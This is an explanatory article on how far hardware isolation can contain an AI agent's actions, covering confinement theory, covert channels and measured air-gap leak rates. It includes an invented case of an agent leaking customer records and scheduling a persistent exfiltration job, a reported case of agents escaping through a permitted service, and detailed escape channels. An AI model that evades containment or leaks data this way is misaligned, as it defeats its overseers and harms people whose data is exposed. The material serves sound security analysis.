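# Whether isolating an AI's hardware can contain actions it has already taken

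## What isolation stops and what an action leaves behind

In computer security, isolation means removing or restricting the physical and network connections between a system and everything else. Security teams use it against intruders and malicious software, and AI developers use it when they test models whose behaviour they do not yet trust. The simplest form is unplugging a machine's network cable or switching off its power, which stops the machine from acting through the connections that were cut. Isolation does not undo what the machine did earlier, so a document it published stays published, and a program it started on a remote computer keeps running.

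### Models, agents and sandboxes

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools that carry out its outputs as actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

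Most of this work requires credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that give access to a service. A stolen credential generally works for the thief just as it does for the owner. The owner can defend against this by rotating the credential, which means replacing it so that the old one stops working.

Developers often run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. The model itself may run elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a setup in which the model runs outside the sandbox and the testing software passes its commands in. "The AI's hardware" can therefore mean two or more machines, and isolating each one has a different effect. Cutting off the model's machine stops new commands, but programs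 already running in the sandbox continue. If the sandbox is cut off instead, those programs are confined, but the model can still act through any other tools it has.

### An agent that somebody unplugs

In an invented case, a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records. At 2:00 a.m. the agent posts a file of customer names on a public website. At 2:05 it creates an account with an email provider. At 2:10 it schedules a job on a server that the company rents in a distant data centre. The job will send any new customer records to the new email account every hour. At 2:15 an engineer notices the odd traffic and unplugs the machine that runs both the agent's model and its sandbox, but the rented server still sends the first batch of records at 3:00.

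The 3:00 delivery doesn't depend on whether the agent misread its instructions or meant harm, because the server needs only its schedule, the program and the address.

### Degrees of isolation

UK AISI classifies an agent's isolation along three axes: the tools the model may use, the protection of the machine hosting the sandbox, and the network traffic allowed. Network isolation has several levels.

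The mildest form of isolation leaves the cable in place and filters the traffic. *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that appears on myctrl.tools, sets out the usual rule, which is to refuse all inbound and outbound traffic except connections that the organisation has approved as essential. In the example, such a filter would probably have stopped the public post and the new account, but it would probably have let the agent reach the rented server, because the company uses that server every day. Exceptions are the weak point of any filter, because a permitted service with its own outside access creates an indirect path. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts how agents at OpenAI turned their only permitted outbound service into a route to the internet.

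A stricter setting blocks all egress, the security term for data leaving an environment over a network. The cable is still in place, so the isolation depends on the equipment that does the blocking. Another NIST control, listed on the website Open Security Architecture, therefore calls for organisations to prevent information from being removed and to test at set intervals whether any can get out.

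An air gap removes the connection altogether. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines an air-gapped computer as one that cannot connect to other computers or network devices physically or wirelessly, so people have to carry data to and from it on something like a USB drive. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a standards group, Josefowitz (2022) quotes a colleague's proposal to add "or wirelessly" to an older definition that mentioned only physical connection. The older definition also allows data to cross the gap if a person moves it by hand. An air gap would have stopped all three of the agent's actions that night, but an employee could still have left the building the next day carrying a file the agent wrote.

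Shielded rooms address a different leak, the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. An observer who picks them up may learn something about the data inside without any cooperation from the system. This is a side channel, and the NIST control in Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage* requires protection against its electromagnetic form. A covert channel, by contrast, deliberately carries information over something never intended for communication, and researchers have built several across air gaps in laboratories. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the more demanding American specification calls for shielding on all six sides, special doors and filters, and a reduction in signal strength of up to 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz. A 100-decibel reduction lets out one ten-billionth of the signal's power, but shielding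 does not stop an employee from carrying data in or out on a USB drive.

The last degree of isolation is to cut the power. NIST's control on emergency shutoff, also on Open Security Architecture, calls for switches that authorised staff can reach and nobody else can trigger. A machine without power can't act, but its disks still hold the weights and any program set to start with the machine, so restoring the power may bring the problem back. Security specialists call this persistence, meaning that unauthorised code or access survives a restart, a repair or the loss of its controller.

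### Preventing, interrupting and undoing

Asking whether isolation works can mean asking whether it can prevent an action, interrupt one under way, or undo one that is finished. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate controls for each: human approval at decision points, live monitoring and interruption while a task runs, and auditing and reversibility afterwards.

Isolation works best as prevention. An agent cannot use a connection that never existed, so nobody has to work out what it would have done with one. But useful agents need connections, and each one has to be secure. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reported that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will not escape.

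How much an interruption prevents depends on its timing. In the example, the agent went unmonitored for fifteen minutes. An engineer who pulled the plug at 2:07 would have been too late for the file and the account but in time to prevent the scheduled job. Stopping an action halfway can also cause new problems, such as leaving a database with half its records in a new format.

Disconnecting a machine sometimes triggers further damage. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* describes a malicious program that regularly checks whether it can reach another machine. When responders disconnect the infected computer, the check fails, and the program may overwrite or encrypt the whole disk. NIST replaced that guide in April 2025, but the warning still applies because a program can be written to act when it loses its connection.

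Undoing an action is a different task, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for doing it exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person or system restoring it must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The posted file fails the last condition as soon as a stranger opens the page. The email account fails the second if only the provider can close it. The scheduled job meets all three only until 3:00, because the company controls the server and no records leave it before then. Unplugging the agent's machine at 2:15 changes none of these conditions, but checking the rented server before 3:00 would have let the company find the job and remove it while it could still be fully undone.

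Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into a five-level scale for the tools that agents use. R0 is for calls that only read. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a bounded leftover that the owner accepts. R3 is the default for destructive changes inside a closed system. R4 covers calls the system does not recognise and any intended delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later. In their register of 536 tools, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those are labelled R4. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the register and nearly all the rest were higher. The count is a poor measure of how often agents take irreversible actions, but it suggests that actions that can't be exactly undone are a normal part of an agent's work.

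Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state does not solve the problem. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context and accumulated information, which an operator can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and databases among the things that restoration generally leaves unchanged. If the company reloaded the agent from its midnight state, the file would still be online, and the agent would have no record of posting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, identifies the reversal of external effects as the rarest form of rollback and concludes that no mechanism inside the agent can repair irreversible ones.

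Incident responders have long had separate words for these jobs. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, eradication as removing what the incident has left in place, for example by deleting malware and disabling breached accounts, and recovery as returning systems to normal operation. By these definitions, the engineer contained the incident on one machine at 2:15. The rented server still had to be contained, and eradication had not begun.

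### Kinds of lasting effect

A lasting effect is any result of an AI's action that continues without the AI. Isolating the AI's hardware helps more with some kinds of effect than with others, and the other measures that can help also depend on the kind.

| Lasting effect | Result of cutting off the source | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed information | Limits it: no further disclosure, but outsiders keep what they have | Takedown requests, warnings to those affected |
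| Copies of weights | Limits an unfinished transfer; leaves a complete copy untouched | Finding and deleting every copy |
| Stolen or newly made credentials | Leaves them untouched | Rotation, expiry, closing accounts |
| Code running on other machines | Ends or limits code that needs instructions from the source; leaves self-sufficient code untouched | Deletion, rebuilding the machine, replacing hardware |
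| Altered data or software | Limits it: no further changes, but existing ones remain | Clean backups, reinstallation |
| Changes carried into later models | Leaves them untouched | Removing the data, retraining |
| Effects on people or physical things | Usually leaves them untouched | Compensation, repair, care |

Disclosure is the clearest case. The older NIST guide had four categories of recoverability, and its example of "Not Recoverable" was sensitive data that an attacker had stolen and posted publicly. It advised organizations to stop working on recovery and instead warn the people affected and prevent the next breach. A takedown is still worth requesting because fewer people will then read the file, but the company cannot know who has already saved it.

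Copied weights are disclosed information that the recipient can also run. A complete copy on other hardware works whether or not the original has power. An owner can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but changing the original weights doesn't affect the copy. Weight files are large, though, so transferring them can take a long time, which gives responders a better chance of interrupting the transfer than they would have with a short password.

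The remedy for stolen credentials lies with whoever issued them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use credentials that expire when a job is complete, and to refuse any agent or key that is not on a trusted register. Both measures work on a company's own systems even if nobody has noticed a theft, but they don't cover the email account in the example, because it belongs to an outside provider and the company may not know it exists.

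Code on other machines varies most in whether isolation stops it. A program that waits for orders from the agent sits idle once the orders stop, unless it was written to do something else, but the hourly job needs no orders and keeps running. Deleting it takes a minute, but somebody has to know it's there, and the record of what the agent did may be on the machine the engineer has just unplugged. Cutting the power also erases anything that machine held only in working memory, which is one reason the older guide lists preserving evidence among the criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. NIST's 2025 guidance tells responders to look for signs of persistence beyond the machines they already know about, and warns that an incident may otherwise continue indefinitely elsewhere. Where a highly skilled attacker's methods remain partly unknown, NIST accepts that the organisation may have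 to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

Backups can repair much of the damage to data, but less cleanly as time passes. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files, let a second writer add legitimate work, and then tried several ways to undo the edits. Restoring the whole saved file brought back the original but erased the second writer's additions. Merging the versions kept additions made in a separate paragraph but left conflicts unresolved where the edits overlapped. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. Altered software is a further problem if the company has already sent it to customers, because it is then running on machines the company does not control.

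Among the effects an action can leave behind, the case for changes to later models relies most on inference. Developers train models on large collections of text that include public web pages, and an agent's posts can end up among them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of data poisoning, in which corrupted training data degrades or biases an agent's decisions. Their warning is about malicious actors, but training works the same way whoever wrote the data. The easiest remedy is to remove the text before training. After training, the surest remedy is to retrain without it, starting from weights saved before the bad data was used.

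Some effects on people and physical things can be reversed, and others can't. Money may be recovered if a bank cooperates, but isolation doesn't undo what a person has already done in response to a false message. Disconnecting an agent that controls physical equipment can even be dangerous. A pump, for example, may stay at its last setting until someone goes and turns it down. In the example, the people affected are the customers whose names are in the file. The company can write to them so they can watch for fraud, but it cannot make their names private again.

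## Theory: what can be proved about confining a program

Isolation works best before an agent has acted, so much depends on how firmly anyone can establish that a program has no way out. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave that question its standard form. Later researchers stated it mathematically and, in one case, proved an answer for a working operating-system kernel. Some writers on AI have concluded from computing theory that nobody can contain a sufficiently capable system.

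### The confinement problem

A customer hands private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Wrong results are evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson's problem is to run the service so that it cannot transmit anything to any program except the customer's. The method has to work for every possible program, including hostile ones. It doesn't have to let every program keep working, so one that tries to escape may get stuck.

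An agent in a sandbox corresponds to the service, and its operator to the customer. The operator worries about the agent's effects as well as secrets, but the problem is much the same, because a program cannot affect anything outside the sandbox without sending something out.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. A service can save the data in its own memory until the owner next calls it, write a file where the owner can find it, or send the owner a message. Other leaks use things not normally thought of as communication. The owner must see a copy of the customer's bill, for example, so the amounts on the bill can encode data. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. File locks can also carry data. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open, and since both programs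 can detect the lock, it can serve as a yes-or-no signal. A service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and a program running alongside can detect the changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the machine. They all depend on a shared resource. If one program's use of something changes what another program experiences, the first can signal to the second by varying its use. Other activity on the machine adds noise but doesn't remove the signal. Encodings from information theory can get a message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero, though the rate may be very low.

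Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, certainly solves the problem. Lampson called it "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output, or taking turns on the processor, involves the operating system. A looser rule lets the program call others if they are either trusted or confined themselves. The customer then has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to find and block every channel that could leak information. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

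Lampson's principle was that the customer should determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system could hold the program to an agreed pattern of activity by slowing it down or adding pointless disk traffic. This may greatly reduce performance. If the customer can accept some leakage, limiting how fast data can leak reduces performance less.

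An air gap comes close to total isolation from networks. The machine still shares a room, a power supply and staff with the rest of the world, and laboratory researchers have measured how fast some of those physical channels carry data.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) replaced the list of leaks with a single condition. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A "user" can be a person or a program.

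To state this exactly, they treated a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and receives a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Call the sequence *w*. Write out_B(*w*) for what user B sees once the machine has carried out *w*, and *w* − A for the same sequence with all of user A's commands deleted. In this slightly simplified notation, A does not interfere with B if and only if, for every possible sequence *w*,

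out_B(*w*) = out_B(*w* − A).

Suppose a confined agent, A, and a program outside the sandbox, B, share a disk with room for one file. B cannot read A's file, and A cannot send B a message. If A saves a file and B then tries to save one, B gets the response "disk full". If A's command is removed from the sequence, B's attempt succeeds. Because the two results differ, A interferes with B, even if every permission on the disk is set correctly. If the designers give A and B separate space, B's result depends only on B's own commands, and the equation holds for every sequence.

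One counterexample is enough to show interference, but showing its absence requires covering infinitely many sequences of commands. Goguen and Meseguer proposed doing this by induction, checking that each kind of command preserves the property. A successful proof gives much stronger assurance than testing, which can try only some of the sequences.

Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, full isolation requires that a group neither affect outsiders nor be affected by them. Containing an agent's actions requires only that the agent not affect outsiders, so in principle it could still receive data. In practice, many forms of communication carry information both ways, because the sender learns whether the receiver was ready.

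Goguen and Meseguer also left out whatever users learn outside the system. An observer who hears the cooling fans speed up can tell that the agent is working hard, but the equation still holds if the model of the machine omits the fans.

### Capacity and tolerable rates

Noninterference treats a leak of one bit a year the same as a leak of a billion bits a second. A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen (1987) used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure leaks in bits. A channel's capacity is the average information the receiver gets from one observation when the sender chooses signals as well as possible. Multiplying the capacity by the number of observations per second gives a rate in bits per second. Observing more often does not always increase the rate, because the sender may not have had time to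 do anything new.

Millen proved that noninterference implies zero information flow, provided the sender's commands are independent of everybody else's. The reverse does not hold, and a very small machine shows why. It has two states, 0 and 1, and any command from any user flips it. The receiver sees only the current state. Let *q* be the probability that everyone other than the sender has flipped it an even number of times. The capacity per observation is then

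C = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

If the receiver knows exactly what the others did, *q* is 1 or 0 and each observation carries one bit. At *q* = 0.9 it carries about 0.53 bits, so ten independent observations a second would give roughly 5 bits per second. At *q* = 0.5 it carries nothing, even though the sender still interferes with the receiver by Goguen and Meseguer's definition. The rate stays at zero only while the receiver neither knows nor controls what the third user does. Noninterference covers the worst case for such users, so it is a safer standard but harder to meet.

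The US Department of Defense had published figures for tolerable leaks before Millen's paper came out. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard in 1985. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses "covert" more broadly than Lampson did, to include both storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read, and timing channels, in which one program affects another's response time.

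The guideline classifies a channel capacity above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed. A maximum below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. The system should, where possible, be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The guideline permits some slow channels because they are deeply embedded in a system's design, and closing them would slow the machine for its legitimate users.

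*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains in more detail how closing covert channels wastes resources and slows systems. Designers can remove some channels by giving each program its own share of a resource, but memory then sits idle in one share while another runs short. Programs running at once on several processors cannot each have a private share of the wiring that connects those processors to memory. The system can instead run only programs of the same security level at the same time, but in the worst case that leaves all but one processor idle. Some measures slow the system less. Blurring the clock that programs can read, which makes timing channels noisier, reduced performance by 5 to 6 per cent on one system.

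Gligor acknowledged that no specific policy justified the Orange Book's numbers, and gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret. In the first, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each of about two million bits. A leak of 10,000 bits per second would release some 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and a prolonged leak would probably attract notice. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a rate that could be ignored under the Orange Book, a key would leak in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that case.

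Rate limits therefore protect large secrets better than small ones, and they give even less protection against actions. If a program outside is already waiting for a yes or a no, one bit is enough to start it. Recording a channel's use helps investigators somewhat, but Gligor noted that they generally can't tell from the record what the sender transmitted, because the sender may have encrypted it first.

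### The seL4 proof

An operating system's kernel controls what every other program can access. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a form of noninterference for the seL4 kernel. Their theorem shows that the kernel, once correctly set up, keeps programs in separate compartments and lets information pass between compartments only where the configuration permits it. The theorem applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

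The proof holds even if all the programs inside are malicious, cooperate with one another, and know the code and configuration of the entire system. Nothing needs to be proved about their behaviour, because the kernel restricts what any of them can do. This meets Lampson's original demand for the channels that the proof covers.

Those channels include memory, the processor's registers and the kernel's own stored data. The work also revealed leaks that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. One arose because seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a compartment that deleted its own reference could find out whether another compartment still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this leak by requiring a spare reference that no compartment can delete. The information-flow project took about 51 person-months and built on an earlier proof of the kernel's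 correctness that took around 25 person-years.

The theorem does not cover timing. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, so a program runs more slowly when another program has displaced its data. Murray and colleagues listed shared caches and devices as timing channels that certainly existed in seL4. A third channel came from programs that overran their turn on the processor by making a request to the kernel at the last moment. The proof also assumes a single processor, devices that do not write directly to memory, and correct hardware and start-up code.

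seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* keeps the current list. On some processor types an automatic tool now checks the translation from C into machine code, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust a few hundred lines of hand-written low-level code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that nobody has tampered with. The foundation concedes that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", because a conclusion about leaks extends only to the channels in the model.

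Closing the timing gap has taken longer than the original proof. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reported that no proof of freedom from timing channels yet existed. Its approach, called time protection, gives programs separate parts of the larger caches and resets the rest of the processor's hidden state at each switch between compartments. It also pads every reset to the same length, so that the duration reveals nothing. Software cannot completely reset all the state in mainstream processors. An experimental open-source processor has an extra instruction that does this, which requires 0.4 per cent more silicon. The paper still assumes one processor core, and it excludes heat, power use, radio emission and sound, because exploiting those generally requires a nearby observer.

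The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), held that September, still described the verification of time protection as ongoing. Sison (2026) explains that it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, a precise statement of what the processor guarantees. The theorem would apply only to chips whose makers honour that contract.

None of this is a proof about the machines that run large AI models, which use many processors at once and devices that write to memory directly. A verified kernel is a more realistic choice for a small computer placed between those machines and the network. Even there, the kernel's configuration could permit a harmful route. Murray and colleagues' theorem allows a policy under which information may pass from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. Information that reaches C through B is then permitted, and the theorem still holds.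 The agents at OpenAI that reached the internet through their one permitted service used a similar indirect path.

### Confinement arguments about AI

Writers on AI took up the problem of confining a program more capable than the people guarding it. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle should be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Much of the danger comes from the answers, which somebody has to read and may act on. A kernel can restrict where an answer goes but can't stop it from persuading the person who reads it.

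Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, restated Lampson's problem as that of keeping an AI from exchanging information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is responsible for the confinement. He suggested, among other things, asking only questions with multiple-choice answers. This limits the channel's capacity, since a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits. Ten such answers carry at most 20 bits, provided the reply times reveal nothing more. That is far too little for a program or a long argument, but enough for a bad recommendation about which of four drugs to manufacture, so the people asking need some way to check the answers.

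Both works treat confinement as worthwhile but incomplete. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) goes further and offers an impossibility proof. The proof rests on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build a second program that gets the first one's verdict on itself and does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the verdict was that it finishes, and stop if the verdict was that it runs forever, so the verdict would be wrong either way.

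Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a containment method that relies on a perfect checker. Call it Harm(*R*, *D*). Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes, and it returns "yes" exactly when running *R* on *D* would harm people. The proof that no such checker can exist is short:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, and then, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
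3. Assume that running *T* is harmless in itself. The new program then causes harm exactly when *T* finishes on *I*.
4. Give the new program to the checker. A "yes" means that *T* finishes, and a "no" means that it runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is valid, so no checker can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones, however much computing power it has.

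### How far the impossibility result reaches

Containment rarely needs a checker of that kind. The theorem does not rule out a checker that may also return "don't know", and an operator can refuse to run whatever it fails to approve, accepting that some harmless programs will be rejected. Rice's theorem, a close relative of the halting result, shows that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute, but it is still possible to prove something about a particular program. Murray and colleagues could prove their theorem about seL4 because they had one program to deal with and could design their proof around it.

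Present language models typically perform a bounded amount of arithmetic for each piece of text they produce, and an operator can stop an agent after a set number of steps. With such a limit, the agent is certain to halt. The hard part is defining harm and predicting how people and other machines will respond to what the agent does, which would be just as hard if the halting problem were solvable.

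The more important reply is that step 2 of the proof, where the new program "does something harmful", assumes the program has some means of doing harm. If the same program runs on a machine whose outputs have no effect on anyone outside, the operator has contained it without having to predict whether it will reach its harmful instruction or run forever, which nobody can do in general. In the terms of noninterference, deleting all of the program's commands changes nothing that an outsider sees, and this holds for any program run on that machine.

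Cutting every output amounts to Lampson's total isolation, which makes the machine useless because it can affect nobody. Once the operator reads an answer or connects a tool, whatever comes through that opening could do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues' result applies here. It rules out a filter that, for all possible programs, lets through every harmless output and blocks every harmful one. An operator who wants useful work from an agent has to accept a filter that sometimes errs, but can choose to make it err towards refusal. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theorem supports, because a builder who is willing to give up some usefulness can still contain the machine.

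### Commands given before the cut

All of these guarantees start at a particular time. Goguen and Meseguer's basic condition compares sequences of commands that begin in the machine's initial state, and it does not include what outsiders already know at that moment. They also defined a conditional version for rules that apply only in certain circumstances, which fits an unplugged cable well. This version deletes only the commands that A gives while the condition holds, so earlier commands stay in both of the sequences being compared.

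The agent that tidied customer records had posted a file, opened an email account and scheduled an hourly job before the engineer unplugged the machine. Here the condition is that the machine is unplugged. The first sequence contains the agent's three actions, the engineer's action, and anything the agent might attempt afterwards. The second omits only those later attempts. An outsider sees the same thing in both cases, including the batch of records that arrives at 3:00, so the engineer's isolation satisfies the definition even though the customers' data continues to leak.

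When the seL4 kernel starts, it gives full control to a first program, which sets up the compartments and then removes itself. Murray and colleagues' proof applies only from that point on. An outsider who copied a password during set-up would still have it afterwards, and this would not contradict the proof. The proof also applies only while its assumptions hold, so a technician who adds a device that can write directly to memory may end the guarantee without any visible change in the system.

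## Laboratory experiments: passing data across an air gap

Proofs about confinement leave out heat, sound, radio emission and power use, but experimenters have measured how much data these can carry to a nearby receiver. They run hostile software on a computer with no network connection, put a receiver within range and count the bits that arrive. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) write in *Talking to the Airgap* that this research began more than 25 years ago. Most of it is about getting data out of the isolated computer, but their experiment sends data in.

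### Software inside, a receiver nearby

These experiments all begin with hostile software already on the isolated machine, holding a secret it has no ordinary way to send. *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) lists tampered supplies, insiders and deception as ways to get the software there, and real attackers have done this.

Some of these programs need more control over the machine than others. The magnetic channel in *ODINI* requires no special privileges and worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that operators often use as a sandbox. The heat channel in *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) also worked from inside one. Both programs only had to make the processor work harder at chosen times, which an ordinary sandbox allows. The USB channel in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) needs administrator rights, which a well-configured sandbox would withhold.

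For an outside attacker, the hardest step is usually getting software onto the isolated hardware. That obstacle doesn't protect an operator who isolates an AI agent out of distrust, because the agent is already inside. To get data out, the agent still needs a cooperating receiver outside that is within range, knows how to read the signal and can pass it on. None of these experiments measures how likely an agent is to have one.

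### Six physical media

A changing current in a wire gives off some radio energy, so software that controls the current can use the wire as a weak transmitter. *RAMBO* (2024) describes malware that transmits this way using a computer's memory. Kaspersky reports that one of Guri's channels has a range of up to seven metres and carries up to 1,000 bits per second, which is fast enough to relay somebody's typing as it happens. Changing currents also produce magnetic fields, which fade faster with distance but pass through metal that stops radio.

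Computers that have speakers and microphones can exchange data by sound without special equipment. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes a 2013 experiment by Hanspach in which laptops 19 metres apart exchanged 20 bits per second at pitches people cannot hear. In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), the receiver is a smartwatch worn by someone who works near the computer.

Optical channels have some of the longest ranges. In a comparison by Staat and colleagues, a laser aimed at an indicator light carried 18,200 bits per second into a machine from 25 metres away, and infrared light carried 100 bits per second to a camera from 130 metres away. Both need a clear line of sight. Heat is much slower and reaches only an adjacent computer. *PowerHammer* describes a channel through the mains wiring, where a sensor picks up changes in the current the computer draws. Choi and colleagues list its rates as 10 and 1,000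 bits per second.

The table covers five studies and takes every figure from the study's own measurements.

| Study | Year | Medium | Distance | Data rate | What had to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guri, *BitWhisper* | 2015 | Heat | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 bits per hour | Malware on two neighbouring computers |
| Guri and colleagues, *ODINI* | 2018 | Magnetic field | About 1 m at the lowest rate, 5 cm at the highest | 1–40 bits per second | Malware; a hidden magnetic sensor |
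| Guri, *SmartAttack* | 2025 | Ultrasound | Tests from 1 to 9 m | 5–50 bits per second | Malware on a computer with speakers and on a smartwatch |
| Staat and colleagues | 2025 | Radio, inbound | 20 m | 1,000 bits per second | Malware on the device; a strong transmitter outside |
| Choi and colleagues | 2026 | USB power, read from a phone's charging state | Phone plugged into the computer | 0.2–0.25 bits per second | Malware with administrator rights; an app on the phone or a person watching it |
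| Choi and colleagues | 2026 | USB power, read by eye from an accessory | Line of sight, no range given | 0.25–1 bit per second | The same malware; a suitable accessory; an observer or camera |
| Choi and colleagues | 2026 | USB power, read by radio | Antenna touching the cable | None given | The same malware; a radio receiver |

The outbound rates suit passwords, encryption keys and short messages, and are far too slow for anything as large as a model's weights.

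### Heat and magnetic fields

In *BitWhisper*, one desktop computer runs a heavy load for minutes at a time, and a neighbouring one detects the heat with its built-in temperature sensors. Guri ran one machine at a steady load and logged the temperature inside the other, moving them apart in steps of 5 centimetres. With the cases almost touching, the neighbour warmed by one degree Celsius after three minutes and by four degrees after 26. Each extra centimetre delayed the first degree of warming by about 0.35 minutes. At 30 to 35 centimetres the neighbour warmed by one degree at most, and beyond 40 it detected no warming.

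The surroundings also affected how quickly heat passed between the computers. When two computers stood on a table in the middle of a room, one took about 25 minutes to warm the other by the first degree. This was longer than for a pair 35 centimetres apart beside a wall, because nothing kept the warm air near them. Ordinary computer use added little noise. Half an hour of writing, browsing and video left the most useful sensor's reading essentially unchanged.

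The channel carries at most eight bits an hour. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key takes 32 hours to cross, and at one bit an hour it takes nearly 11 days. The short range is only a limited obstacle, because workplaces with isolated networks often give an employee a separate computer for each network at the same desk. The channel also works in both directions. In one demonstration, a computer sent a nearby computer a command to aim and fire a toy rocket.

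*ODINI* concerns computers inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. A processor draws more current when it works harder, and the current produces a slowly changing magnetic field. Guri and colleagues calculated that a metal case up to 3 millimetres thick weakens this field by at most 5 decibels, which leaves more than half its strength. Some shielded rooms weaken radio signals at 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, but that figure does not measure how well they block slowly changing magnetic fields.

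The experimenters then sent data from three computers to a magnetic sensor and counted the wrong bits, abandoning a setting once about 30 per cent were wrong. At 1 bit per second there were no errors out to 60 centimetres. At one metre a server had none, a desktop computer had 10 per cent and a compact desktop had 20 per cent. Faster transmission had a shorter range. At 10 bits per second the data arrived intact at 20 centimetres, but at 40 centimetres between 25 and 28 per cent of the bits were wrong. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance reduces its strength to an eighth.

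Errors slow a channel but don't necessarily block it, because the sender can add redundancy. If errors flip bits at random, Millen's capacity formula gives the most information each received bit can carry. With 10 per cent errors, this is 0.53 bits, so the desktop at one metre would need at least eight minutes to deliver a 256-bit key, compared with just over four without errors. With the compact computer's 20 per cent error rate, it is 0.28 bits, and the key would take at least 15 minutes.

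The evidence about the cage itself is weaker. Guri and colleagues put a desktop computer in a Faraday cage and had it produce one steady signal, which a sensor a metre away registered at about 1.7 times the background. The signal carried no message. The paper reports its error counts without mentioning a cage, so the one-metre error rates can't be taken as results for a shielded computer. The claim that data can escape a shielded computer is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from this signal and the calculation about metal cases.

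### Ultrasound and USB power

For *SmartAttack*, Guri played ultrasound from a laptop and from two kinds of loudspeaker, and recorded it on a smartwatch at distances of one to nine metres. The laptop's slowest transmission, at 5 bits per second, arrived without errors at every distance. At 20 bits per second, about 4 per cent of bits were wrong at five, seven and eight metres, and none at six or nine. At 50 bits per second, the error rate varied irregularly with distance. It was 8.3 per cent at one metre, zero from two to four, 12.5 per cent at six, 100 per cent at eight, and zero at nine.

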